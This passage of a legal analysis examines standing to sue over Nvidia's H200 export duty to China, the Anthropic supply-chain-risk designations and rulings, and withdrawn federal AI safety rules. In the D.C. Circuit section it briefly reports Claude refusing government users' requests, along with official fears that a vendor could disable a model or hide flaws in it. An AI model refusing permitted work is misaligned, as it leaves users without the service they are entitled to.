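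The trade stopped in November. Kress, by then interim chief executive, said Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Huang had resigned the week before. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) reported that Beijing had already been refusing most deliveries.

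The legal arrangement remains in place although the sales have stopped. The proclamation keeps the duty in effect until someone expressly changes it. BIS tightened other chip rules in November, but *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, does not list repeal of the case-by-case policy for the H200 among the main changes. As of December 2026, Nvidia could probably resume sales on the January terms if it wanted to and Beijing agreed.

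### Three objections to the charge

Section 4815(c) of ECRA provides that "no fee may be charged in connection with" an application for an export licence. The obvious purpose is to keep an agency from having a financial reason to grant more licences. House members raised this concern about the 25 percent charge in a letter released by the office of Representative Gabe Amo.

The 15 percent payment looks like a plain violation of the fee ban, although the lack of paperwork might have made it hard to prove. The government has a better defence of the 25 percent charge, because it is a customs duty under a different statute, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act. The law firm ArentFox Schiff suggests in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* that the government may have chosen a duty to avoid the ban. Government lawyers could add that the duty would not apply to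 chips made in the United States, even if they went to China, and that it might apply to some chips imported for domestic use.

Dong replies that the government has only changed where it collects the money. The Congressional Research Service thinks the words "in connection with" arguably cover a fee charged under another statute, and that is probably the better reading of what Congress wanted. But a plaintiff suing BIS outside the APA must show a clear violation, and a judge could reasonably say that an import duty is not clearly a licence fee. Collecting the money as an import duty therefore helps the government more than it would in an ordinary case, where the judge would choose the better reading.

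Dong's second objection is that only Congress can impose taxes. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court distinguished a fee that pays for a service from a charge that raises revenue. The 15 percent payment was unrelated to the cost of processing licences, and no statute authorised it.

The government can cite Section 232 as authority for the 25 percent duty, which lets the President "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that this power includes charging fees, and it repeated in *Learning Resources* that Section 232 authorises duties. The proclamation cites a finding that the United States fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs.

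However, the duty does very little to adjust imports. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumer products and public agencies, and lets the Commerce Secretary add other uses. In *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, the law firm White & Case describes the duty as applying to chips not intended for use in the United States. Trump had also announced the H200 deal two weeks before the Commerce Secretary sent him the report that was supposed to justify it.

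Customs law normally refunds most of the duty on goods that an importer re-exports, but the proclamation excludes such refunds. Earlier tariffs on steel and aluminium excluded them too, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. On the whole the statutory argument against the duty is good, but courts have traditionally deferred to Presidents on Section 232.

The Export Clause of the Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The clause was a doubtful basis for objecting to the 15 percent payment, because H20s went to China from Taiwan and may never have been exported from a state. H200s, by contrast, do leave from the United States. The Supreme Court has struck down taxes on shipping documents and on insurance for exported goods because they burdened the process of exporting, but has upheld a general income tax on a company that mostly exported.

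Government lawyers would argue that the duty falls on an import. But the chips enter the country only because BIS requires them to be tested there before they can go to China, and the Congressional Research Service notes that a court could therefore treat the duty as a tax on goods already on their way abroad. The government could not easily call the duty a fee for the testing, because the duty rises with the price of the chips and the exporter has to use an independent laboratory.

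Sending the chips through the United States thus gave the government an answer to the fee ban but made the Export Clause problem worse. That problem is probably the strongest objection to the January arrangement, because it does not depend on ECRA and Congress could not fix it by passing a law.

The duty also changed which court would hear the case. Suits over tariffs go to the Court of International Trade, a specialist federal court in New York, where importers regularly sue. Whoever paid the duty could seek a refund there.

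### Those whom the licence hurts

Dong reasons that if Trump granted the licences only because of the payments, any business that the licences hurt can blame the unlawful charge. Her possible plaintiffs therefore include chipmakers, server makers, cloud companies, AI developers, chip customers and trade associations. Her article came out in January 2026, before any H200s had shipped, and later events have weakened several of her examples.

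Rival chipmakers have the simplest case, which is ordinary competitor standing. Huawei, Baidu and Cambricon sell AI chips in China and lose business when Nvidia can sell there. The same applies to Chinese server makers such as Inspur. The loss may have been modest, because Beijing was steering buyers towards domestic chips anyway. Nvidia has since stopped selling there, so a rival that sued now would have to show that sales were likely to resume.

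Cloud companies such as Oracle and Amazon rent computing power abroad to Chinese firms, which may rent less if they can buy chips. Dong cites a D.C. Circuit case in which oil companies could challenge a rule that helped biofuel producers, so the competing businesses need not be identical. But since 19 November 2026 BIS has required a licence to supply chips to a data centre that provides Chinese-owned companies with more computing power than roughly 750 H200s. A cloud company that lost Chinese customers today would struggle to show that the H200 licences, rather than this rule, had caused the loss.

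American AI developers would rely on a longer chain of causation. The licence lets DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, buy chips, DeepSeek trains a better model, and OpenAI or Anthropic loses customers to it. After the 2025 fuel case, a judge could infer most of this from common sense. A developer would also have to show that the legal H200s made its rivals noticeably stronger than they already were, which is harder. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy.

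American customers could complain about delays to their orders. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, has limited capacity, so H200s for China may displace chips for Microsoft or a university, or for other TSMC customers such as Apple. Some analysts shared this worry, according to *Export Controls*, by the think tank CSIS.

The exporter's certification helps such a plaintiff because BIS would hardly have required it if diversion were impossible, but the government would produce the signed certificate as evidence that no order was delayed. If the plaintiff proved the certificate false, she would have shown that Nvidia broke a BIS regulation, not that BIS broke a statute. The Chinese sales were also small, at about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter to October. A small loss is enough for standing, but the plaintiff still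 has to identify an order that came late or cost more.

Trade associations can sue for their members if at least one member has standing, the suit fits the association's purpose, and no member needs to take part individually. Dong suggests the Semiconductor Industry Association, which is an odd choice because Nvidia, AMD and Intel all belong to it. Her other suggestion, the Frontier Model Forum, is more interesting. Its members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and its purpose is AI safety and security. It could establish standing through a member's lost sales and then argue about the danger of the chips. This is about the only option on her list that would bring the public's fear of what Chinese buyers will do with the chips into a lawsuit. Members of the public who sued on their own would still face the problems of remote and shared risk that defeat most suits over AI safety.

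### Those whom the charge hurts

The charge hurts Chinese buyers if Nvidia raises its prices to cover it. The Supreme Court held in *General Motors Corp. v. Tracy* (1997) that customers can challenge a tax on their supplier. If Nvidia absorbs the charge instead, it hurts American states, because Nvidia makes less profit and pays less state tax.

Most states tax a share of a company's profit that depends on how much it sells there. Dong gives the formula, in which the tax is the state's rate, times the company's net income, times the state's share of the company's total sales. Suppose Nvidia sells $10 billion of chips to China, pays 25 percent and absorbs all of it. Its net income falls by $2.5 billion. If 20 percent of its sales are in California, which taxes corporations at 8.84 percent, the state loses:

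$2.5 billion × 0.20 × 0.0884 = $44.2 million

If Nvidia passes on half the charge, California loses about $22 million in tax, and if it passes on all of it, the state loses nothing. Under the same assumptions, if Nvidia had absorbed the whole charge on the $2.4 billion it actually sold in the quarter to October, California would have lost about $10.6 million. Nvidia has said that it might not be able to pass on all or any of the 15 percent payment, which helps the states' case. However, it has become more doubtful that judges should count lost tax as an injury at all.

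A buyer and a state could not both claim injury from the same dollar of the charge. Each would need evidence of Nvidia's pricing, which Nvidia has little reason to volunteer.

### Whether the licence would survive

Redressability depends on what the government would do if a court struck down the charge. BIS might keep approving sales, or the government might refuse to grant licences without its share.

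| Plaintiff | Charge ends, sales continue | Charge ends, sales stop |
|---|---|---|
| Rival chipmakers, cloud companies, AI developers, delayed customers | No better off, and worse off if the chips become cheaper | Better off |
| Chinese buyers | Pay less if Nvidia had passed on the charge | Lose the chips |
| Taxing states | Collect more if Nvidia had absorbed the charge | Lose the tax on the remaining profit |
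| Nvidia and AMD | Keep more of the revenue | Lose the sales |

The first row depends on the court making one prediction, and the other three depend on it making the opposite one. In the California example, suppose that Nvidia would earn a $5 billion profit on the $10 billion of sales without the charge. With the charge, the state collects $44.2 million from those sales. It would collect $88.4 million if the charge ended and the sales continued, and nothing if the sales ended. If the state won its case, it could therefore either gain or lose $44.2 million.

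Trump's own words are the best evidence that the licences depended on the money. He said that if he was going to allow H20 sales, he wanted Huang "to pay us as a country something". But the administration had told Nvidia in July 2025 that it could resume sales, before anyone had announced a payment. In its January rule, BIS justifies the new policy on security grounds and does not mention the duty. The evidence is mixed, and a judge would be guessing about the President's decision, which is much harder to predict than how motorists buy petrol.

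A rival chipmaker could avoid much of the guessing by challenging the licence instead of the charge. It would argue that BIS may not grant a licence in exchange for a fee, so the court should set the licence aside. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court held that people can challenge a decision that rests on a legal mistake even if the agency might lawfully make the same decision again. The chipmaker's argument would have worked well against the August 2025 bargain, in which the payment bought the licence. It is weaker against the January arrangement, because BIS grants the licence under one statute and the President imposes the duty under another.

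Dong is therefore right that many businesses suffered an injury, but "the path to the courthouse" is not as clear as she says. Nvidia and AMD have the easiest case because they are the companies that pay. They can seek a refund, which would redress their injury whatever happened to future licences, but they do not want to jeopardise those licences.

### The AI diffusion rule

In January 2025, just before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI diffusion rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips across most of the world, with easier terms for close allies. It also put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, those whose weights are not published (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). Most of its requirements were to apply from 15 May. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would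 rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff to ignore it. AI companies and allied governments had objected to the rule, according to Mondaq. BIS did not formally remove most of it until November 2026, so the rule formally remained for another eighteen months with almost no effect.

Chipmakers welcomed the rule's withdrawal. People who worried about powerful AI spreading to hostile governments could not show that the withdrawal threatened them in particular. A data-centre operator in Norway may have had competitor standing, because it lost the easier access to chips that the rule would have given it over a competitor in Malaysia. But it would have had no good legal claim. ECRA did not require BIS to adopt the rule, the APA was unavailable, and courts presume that they cannot review a decision not to enforce.

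The November 2026 rule that ended the diffusion rule also imposed new restrictions, and the companies they affect are much better potential plaintiffs. The rule adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Data centres that already serve Chinese-owned companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. An operator that loses a customer because of the rule has an obvious injury.

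The operator might also argue that BIS lacks the authority for its rule. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and the operator could say that Congress would not need the bill if BIS already had that power. BIS would answer that it is controlling where chips go, not the rental of computing power. BIS would probably win, since the operator would have to point to a clear prohibition. BIS (2026) also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. An ordinary agency would have to explain why other officials wrote its rule, but without the APA this is unlikely to matter in court.

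### Lawsuits so far

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued the government over the Nvidia and AMD payments. In the closest case, two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January. They argued that ECRA forbids the payments, but asked only to see Nvidia's records.

Other importers have successfully challenged a charge in court. After the Supreme Court ruled against the emergency tariffs in *Learning Resources*, a judge of the Court of International Trade ordered refunds for every company that had paid them, including those that had never sued. The government is appealing, according to ABC News' *Government fights trade judge's order for tariff refunds to all importers* (2026). It argues that Supreme Court precedent forbids such universal relief, Law360 reports in *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ*. If the order survives, Nvidia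 might one day recover its chip duty through another company's lawsuit. That company would still need standing to challenge the duty, and few companies besides Nvidia and AMD are likely to have paid it.

A different export decision on frontier AI, this one a restriction, has led to a lawsuit. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled access to them. Within two weeks Legion, an American start-up that makes software for lawyers and has Canadian staff, sued the government in Washington, saying that the loss of the models threatened its existence. Legion was only a customer of Anthropic, but it could point to a service it had been using and lost.

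## Buying AI and excluding AI suppliers

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Department of War gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Less than eight months later it barred Anthropic from its supply chain as a security risk. Anthropic's injury was so plain that the 59-page ruling in its California case has no section on standing. By contrast, few people who object to the terms on which the department buys AI from other suppliers can get a judge to review the purchase.

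### From contract talks to two designations

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found most of the history undisputed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets by itself. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written for. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

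On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and told him the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk unless he agreed by 5 p.m. on the 27th. He also raised the possibility of declaring Claude essential under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next afternoon President Trump posted an order telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth posted his order to military contractors.

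The paperwork came afterwards. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page memorandum describing Anthropic as a hostile party. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the determination rested on two statutes. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. Anthropic had to contest each designation in a different court.

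| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | FASCSA, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Who can use it | The Secretary of War | The head of any agency, for that agency's purchases |
| What the supplier loses | Work on national security systems | The agency's information-technology contracts and subcontracts |
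| Where to sue | An ordinary federal trial court, under the APA | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Exclusion upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Neither designation could support the President's order to the whole government. Section 3252 covers only defence purchasing. Lawfare pointed out that a government-wide ban under FASCSA would have required separate orders from the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence, after an interagency process and 30 days' notice.

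### What Anthropic won in California

Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything without a trial. Anthropic's strongest claim was that the government had punished it for speaking. A plaintiff making that claim must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

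Government lawyers said the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that the company's public statements had made no difference. Lin answered that the two restrictions had been in force for two years while officials praised the product. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department had also told the court it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, so signing the contract would not have protected the company.

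The government normally has more control over its contractors' speech than over the public's, because it needs to run its own operations. Lin held that this rule did not apply because a customer can stop buying from a supplier, but forbidding thousands of other companies to deal with that supplier is regulation. She added that Anthropic would have won under the contractor rule too.

Anthropic also won on due process, because it had no chance to respond before the designation took effect. Lin thought a response could have made a difference. The memorandum mainly cited the risk that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and that the department tests each new version before installing it. By the time of the ruling, the government had stopped defending that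 argument and was relying on the risk that a future version might contain hidden flaws.

Under the APA, Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, so a supplier that argues openly about contract terms is not the "adversary" it describes. She also found no sign that anyone had considered less drastic measures before Hegseth declared them unavailable. A department regulation requires the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, who was in charge of the negotiation, had assessed it himself.

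The APA claims against the other agencies depended on whether each had taken final action by early March. Lin found that eight of them, including the Treasury and the State Department, had done so when they ended their use of Claude, which lost Anthropic a client and the chance of future business. The agencies had called this internal IT housekeeping. Lin found no final action by the Departments of Health and Human Services, Commerce and Veterans Affairs, the Securities and Exchange Commission or NASA. Veterans Affairs, for example, had only suspended access "until further guidance". Those five escaped the APA claim but still lost on free speech and due process, which do not depend on final agency action.

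Anthropic lost completely only on its ultra vires claim against the President's order. Lin rejected that claim under *Dalton*. The company had mentioned four procurement statutes only in passing and did not sue under any of them. It also had not shown that the President clearly lacked constitutional authority of his own. A plaintiff who identified one procurement statute and explained how the order violated it might do better.

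Lin decided to cancel the designation and Hegseth's order and to bar the agencies from carrying out the measures. Anthropic had estimated that the measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Lin did not require anyone to buy Claude, and any agency may still lawfully end its contracts. The government had already appealed her March preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, where both sides asked for a pause until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

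### How the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion

The judges in Washington applied a broader definition. Under FASCSA, the risk is that "any person may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny or disrupt its use. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave the verbs their dictionary meanings, so "manipulate" means to arrange or control something skilfully and "deny" means to decline to grant something. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates its product and denies its use by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. The majority accepted that the company's intentions were noble but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

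Anthropic repeated that it had no way to switch Claude off. Katsas replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department cannot keep using an old one forever. The D.C. Circuit also noted that Claude had refused government users' requests more than once, and that a dispute over a military operation abroad had left the department unsure whether Claude would work as needed. Lin had given the same evidence much less weight. The refusals she discussed were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked to fix them. In the military case, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the operation, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that he had no objection.

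Part of the difference is that the majority said it owed the department more deference because the case involved national-security assessments. It let Hegseth make a "clean break" with the company without examining every contractor's use of Claude to find a milder remedy. Lin also deferred to the department, but still looked for evidence that Hegseth had considered a milder remedy.

FASCSA requires an agency to give the supplier notice and a chance to respond before it acts, unless the matter is urgent. Hegseth declared urgency in a single sentence. Anthropic (2026) states in its opening brief that it received his determination on 19 March, more than two weeks after he signed it. The majority held that any mistake was harmless, because Anthropic then replied and Hegseth refused in June to reconsider. That reasoning is in tension with *Hesai*, decided five weeks earlier, in which the same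 court would not presume that an early reply was useless. An official who has already announced a "final" decision is harder to persuade than one who is still making up his mind, though the majority could answer that Anthropic's arguments had by then been tried and had failed.

On free speech, the two courts disagree about the facts. Katsas found that the department had excluded Anthropic over a contract term, not its views on AI regulation. The timing gives him some support, since Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without reprisal and the department acted only after the refusal. The language of the posts and the memorandum supports Lin's contrary finding. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with her reading of section 3252, but the findings about motive still conflict.

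Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute, reasoning that "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious code, so it should likewise mean a deliberately subversive act that relies on deception. On her reading, a contractor who openly enforces a restriction the government dislikes is not a supply-chain risk. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

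On the text alone, the question is close. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list, which suggests that the others do not require malice, and it wrote "any person" where section 3252 has "adversary". Henderson's point about consequences is harder to answer. Most software licences restrict what the customer may do, and many vendors build the restrictions into the product. If such restrictions are enough for a designation, the definition covers nearly all suppliers, and the only real limit left is the requirement that exclusion be necessary.

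### The case for the government

The government's best argument holds even if Anthropic is not hostile. A commander who relies on a model needs to know that it will do what he orders, and neither he nor the developer can fully predict its behaviour by inspecting it. At the oral argument in May, Katsas asked the lawyers to set aside the "crazy rhetoric" and the idea of a kill switch, because the department would still have an unpredictable model, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box".

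Every frontier model is a black box, though, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than the others in this respect. Anthropic differed from other suppliers because it had refused a use on principle and might do so again. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the judges there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". Thayer, whose brief was the only one on the government's side, adds that a vendor who can withhold a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage, and that officials accountable to the President and the public should decide how to fight a war.

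That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but it is harder to say why the department also needed a designation. The department said that ending its own contracts would not remove Claude from the systems that other contractors build for it. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought a clean break was reasonable. The department's argument does less to justify Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings, which the government conceded no statute authorised.

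In October, Anthropic petitioned the full D.C. Circuit for a rehearing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that an American company now gets less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations. Anthropic also challenged the harmless-error holding and the finding on motive. The petition was still undecided when Morse wrote about it on 20 November. Until the court changes the ruling, Anthropic's California victory protects its business with other agencies and its private dealings with military contractors, but not its place in the department's own supply chain.

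### Who cannot use the review clause

Under FASCSA's review clause, 41 U.S.C. § 1327, only a party that has been notified of an exclusion can petition for review, and it has 60 days to do so. The clause bars bid protests and every other kind of review, so other parties mostly cannot challenge an exclusion, even if they have standing.

Contractors that had built Claude into their products are the clearest example. They had to remove it or risk losing their contracts, so the cost is a concrete injury that the exclusion caused and a court could remedy. TechNet (2026) and three other trade associations told the courts that their members had to re-engineer products and did not know which rules applied to them. But the statute requires the agency to notify the supplier it is excluding. A contractor could argue that an instruction to remove Claude makes it a notified party too, which appears to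 be an open question. If that argument failed, the contractor could still claim its costs under its contract, because section 1327 does not change the ordinary law on contract disputes. It would probably get money but no ruling on the exclusion.

The number of contractors the measures bind is also uncertain. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that government lawyers told Lin the section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers or as a general tool for writing software. Yet Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that, after the September ruling, lawyers at another firm suggested contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products altogether. A contractor that drops Claude out of caution would have trouble blaming the government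 for the cost, since government lawyers could say that no order required it.

Users have a weaker claim to standing. A government analyst who loses a tool she prefers has suffered little that a court would count as an injury, and she has no right to choose her employer's software. Rival developers gain sales from the exclusion. They may fear that the department will later treat them the same way, but that harm is not imminent. Members of the public who want the military to keep Anthropic's two restrictions have no injury distinct from anyone else's.

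Many of these people filed amicus briefs instead. The D.C. Circuit received fifteen briefs supporting Anthropic, from groups including Catholic theologians, former defence officials and civil-liberties organisations. The main union of federal employees filed one in California, according to a Law360 list. Courts differ in how freely they accept such briefs. After granting five requests, the California court let anyone else file for or against the preliminary injunction without asking permission (the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Amicus Curiae Briefs* (2026)). The D.C. Circuit rejected a one-page brief from an individual and a late one from a group called the Human Flag Association.

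The briefs affected the California ruling. Judge Lin cited the trade associations, and 38 people who work on AI at other companies, as evidence that the measures would deter others from speaking. But an amicus cannot appeal or continue a case after the parties settle. If Anthropic and the department had signed their contract in March, the court would probably not have heard the contractors' complaints.

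### Buying on permissive terms

The department could also make the reverse decision and buy a model from a developer that accepts "all lawful uses", and critics might think the terms should have ruled out mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. This is realistic, because OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Amodei told his staff that its safeguards were "safety theater".

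The old rule is that the government can buy from whom it likes. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940), steel companies challenged a minimum wage that Labor Secretary Frances Perkins had set for firms selling to the government. A statute required her to use the wage prevailing in the "locality", and the companies said she had defined the locality far too broadly. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing. It reasoned that the government, like a private business, may "determine those with whom it will deal" and set its own terms. The statute limited Perkins for the government's benefit and gave sellers no enforceable right. The justices also worried that lawsuits would delay the government's purchases.

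If a would-be seller could not object to the terms of a purchase, a bystander had no chance. (Lin cited *Perkins* in the Anthropic case for a different point. Because the department can choose its suppliers freely, it could enforce Hegseth's order simply by not renewing the contracts of companies that ignored it.)

Congress and the courts have since relaxed the rule for sellers. In 1952 Congress allowed suppliers to contest wage decisions like Perkins's. In *Scanwell Laboratories v. Shaffer* (1970), the D.C. Circuit let a company that had lost an airport-equipment contract sue under the APA, reasoning that losing bidders would enforce procurement law on the public's behalf. Today a losing bidder can file a bid protest either with the Government Accountability Office, a congressional agency, or with the Court of Federal Claims, a specialist court.

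Only an "interested party" may protest. In 2001 the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, held that this means an actual or prospective bidder whose direct economic interest the contract would affect. The plaintiffs were federal employees and their union, who were challenging a decision to give the employees' work to a contractor. The employees stood to lose their jobs, but they lacked standing because they were not bidders. A civil-liberties group that objects to an AI contract has an even weaker case, since it has neither a bid nor a job at stake.

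### Companies that want the contract

Even a company in the same business can lose a challenge if the unlawful decision did not harm it. In 2018 the Department of Defense invited bids for JEDI, a cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years, to be awarded to a single company. Oracle objected that the law favoured several winners. In *Oracle America, Inc. v. United States* (2020), the Federal Circuit let stand a finding that choosing a single winner was unlawful, but Oracle still lost. Bidders needed at least three data centres that already met a federal security standard, and Oracle did not have them when it bid. The judges accepted that the department would have kept this requirement however many winners it chose, so the illegality had not harmed Oracle.

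Amazon did better when it challenged the same contract, which Microsoft won in 2019. It persuaded a judge to halt the work by showing that the department had probably misjudged part of Microsoft's price proposal. Amazon had come close to winning, so it plausibly lost because of the error. The department cancelled JEDI in 2021 and later divided its replacement among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The dispute supports the concern in *Perkins*, as the military waited more than four years from the first invitation to bid to the replacement contracts.

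*Percipient.ai, Inc. v. United States* (2025) more closely resembles how the government buys AI. Percipient sells software that uses AI to find objects in satellite images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses such images for the military, hired a large contractor, CACI, to build a system for managing them. Percipient could not do the whole job and did not bid. It later complained that the agency had let CACI develop its own image-recognition software and had ignored a statutory preference for existing commercial products.

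A three-judge panel let Percipient sue, reasoning that the statute would otherwise be hard to enforce because the makers of commercial components are often not bidders. The full Federal Circuit reheard the case and dismissed it in August 2025. It held that the bidder requirement applies to every kind of protest, including one that alleges a violation of law in connection with a procurement, and that a would-be subcontractor does not meet it.

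Frontier models often reach the military through a larger contractor, as Claude did through companies such as Palantir. A small firm might sell software that blocks unlawful searches of Americans' data, and the main contractor might decide not to include it. The firm would have the best reason of any plaintiff to raise the public's concern in court, because it would lose a sale, but after *Percipient.ai* it cannot file a bid protest.

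A developer that bids directly could protest an "any lawful use" clause by arguing that it restricts competition more than the department's needs justify. It must object before bidding closes, because the Federal Circuit treats later complaints about the terms as waived. Judges also give the military wide latitude to define its needs. On the D.C. Circuit's current reading of FASCSA, the protest would also show that the developer wants to withhold some uses of its product, which is close to what the department called a supply-chain risk.

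Many AI purchases may be outside the protest system. The $200 million agreement of July 2025 was an "other transaction", a type of arrangement that Congress created for research and prototypes and exempted from most procurement rules. Judges of the Court of Federal Claims have disagreed about when they can hear protests over such agreements.

Critics without a bid would therefore have to sue as members of the public. Paying taxes would not give them standing, because the Supreme Court held in *Frothingham v. Mellon* (1923) that a federal taxpayer generally cannot contest how the government spends its money. The government also has a good argument that the contract does not cause the injury. An "all lawful uses" clause lets officials do only what the law already permits, so if an analyst later uses the model to search Americans' location data, the injury comes from the search. A person who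 learned that she was in the data could challenge the search, but she would probably not learn of it, and even if she won, the contract would stand.

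## Safety rules that are withdrawn or left voluntary

A President can revoke an executive order by signing another one, but an agency that repeals a regulation has to give reasons that a court will accept and usually has to invite public comment first. Apart from export controls, every federal safeguard on frontier AI development has so far been one that officials can drop quickly. People who object when a safeguard is withdrawn have therefore had very few grounds to sue.

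### Orders, guidance and unfinished rules

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth later raised in his dispute with Anthropic, to require developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The reports had to cover how the developer protected the model and how the model performed in safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the President, so he did not have to give reasons for revoking it.

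Executive orders normally end with a clause saying that they create no enforceable rights, so no one can sue merely because an agency disobeyed the order. The clause does not protect officials who break a statute or violate the Constitution while carrying out an order. Importers won in *Learning Resources* even though the tariff orders contained the same clause. Revoking Biden's order broke no statute, because Congress had never required the reports it called for.

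A plaintiff would have struggled to show an injury anyway. The voters in *Akins* had standing because they could not see financial records that, they argued, a statute made public. Developers sent their safety reports to the Commerce Department in confidence, so the public lost no information it had been entitled to see.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, tells agencies how they may use and buy AI. Its main 2024 memorandum gave them until that December to test any system that could affect people's safety or rights, or else stop using it. On 3 April 2025 OMB replaced its AI memoranda with new ones that still require testing of "high-impact" uses but drop separate duties to look for discrimination and, where practicable, to let people opt out.

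Some OMB guidance can be challenged in court because OMB, unlike the President, is an agency. In early 2025 a judge in Washington blocked an OMB memorandum that froze federal grants, after non-profits showed that they were losing money. The AI memoranda are harder to challenge because they govern how agencies behave internally. If an algorithm wrongly cut a woman's disability benefits, she could sue over the cut, but the old memorandum gave her no right to insist that the algorithm be tested. A 2020 statute did require OMB to issue some guidance on AI, so withdrawing the guidance altogether would have been legally riskier than rewriting it.

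In September 2024 BIS proposed a regulation that would have made the reports to the Commerce Department a standing requirement. Developers above the threshold, and owners of the largest computing clusters, would have had to answer its questions every quarter. BIS took comments for a month and never issued a final version. A proposal binds nobody, so a challenger has almost no grounds to sue when an agency lets one lapse. A formal withdrawal is slightly easier to challenge. In 2004 the D.C. Circuit ordered the federal mine-safety agency to better explain why it had withdrawn a proposal on toxic substances in the air of mines. The miners' union, whose members breathed that air, had brought the case.

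If BIS had finalized the reporting rule, its repeal would probably have been easier to contest than the repeal of a BIS chip rule. Chip rules are issued under ECRA, which bars APA review. The reporting rule was proposed under the Defense Production Act, which exempts regulations from the APA's rulemaking procedures but apparently not from its judicial review provisions.

### What a final rule would change

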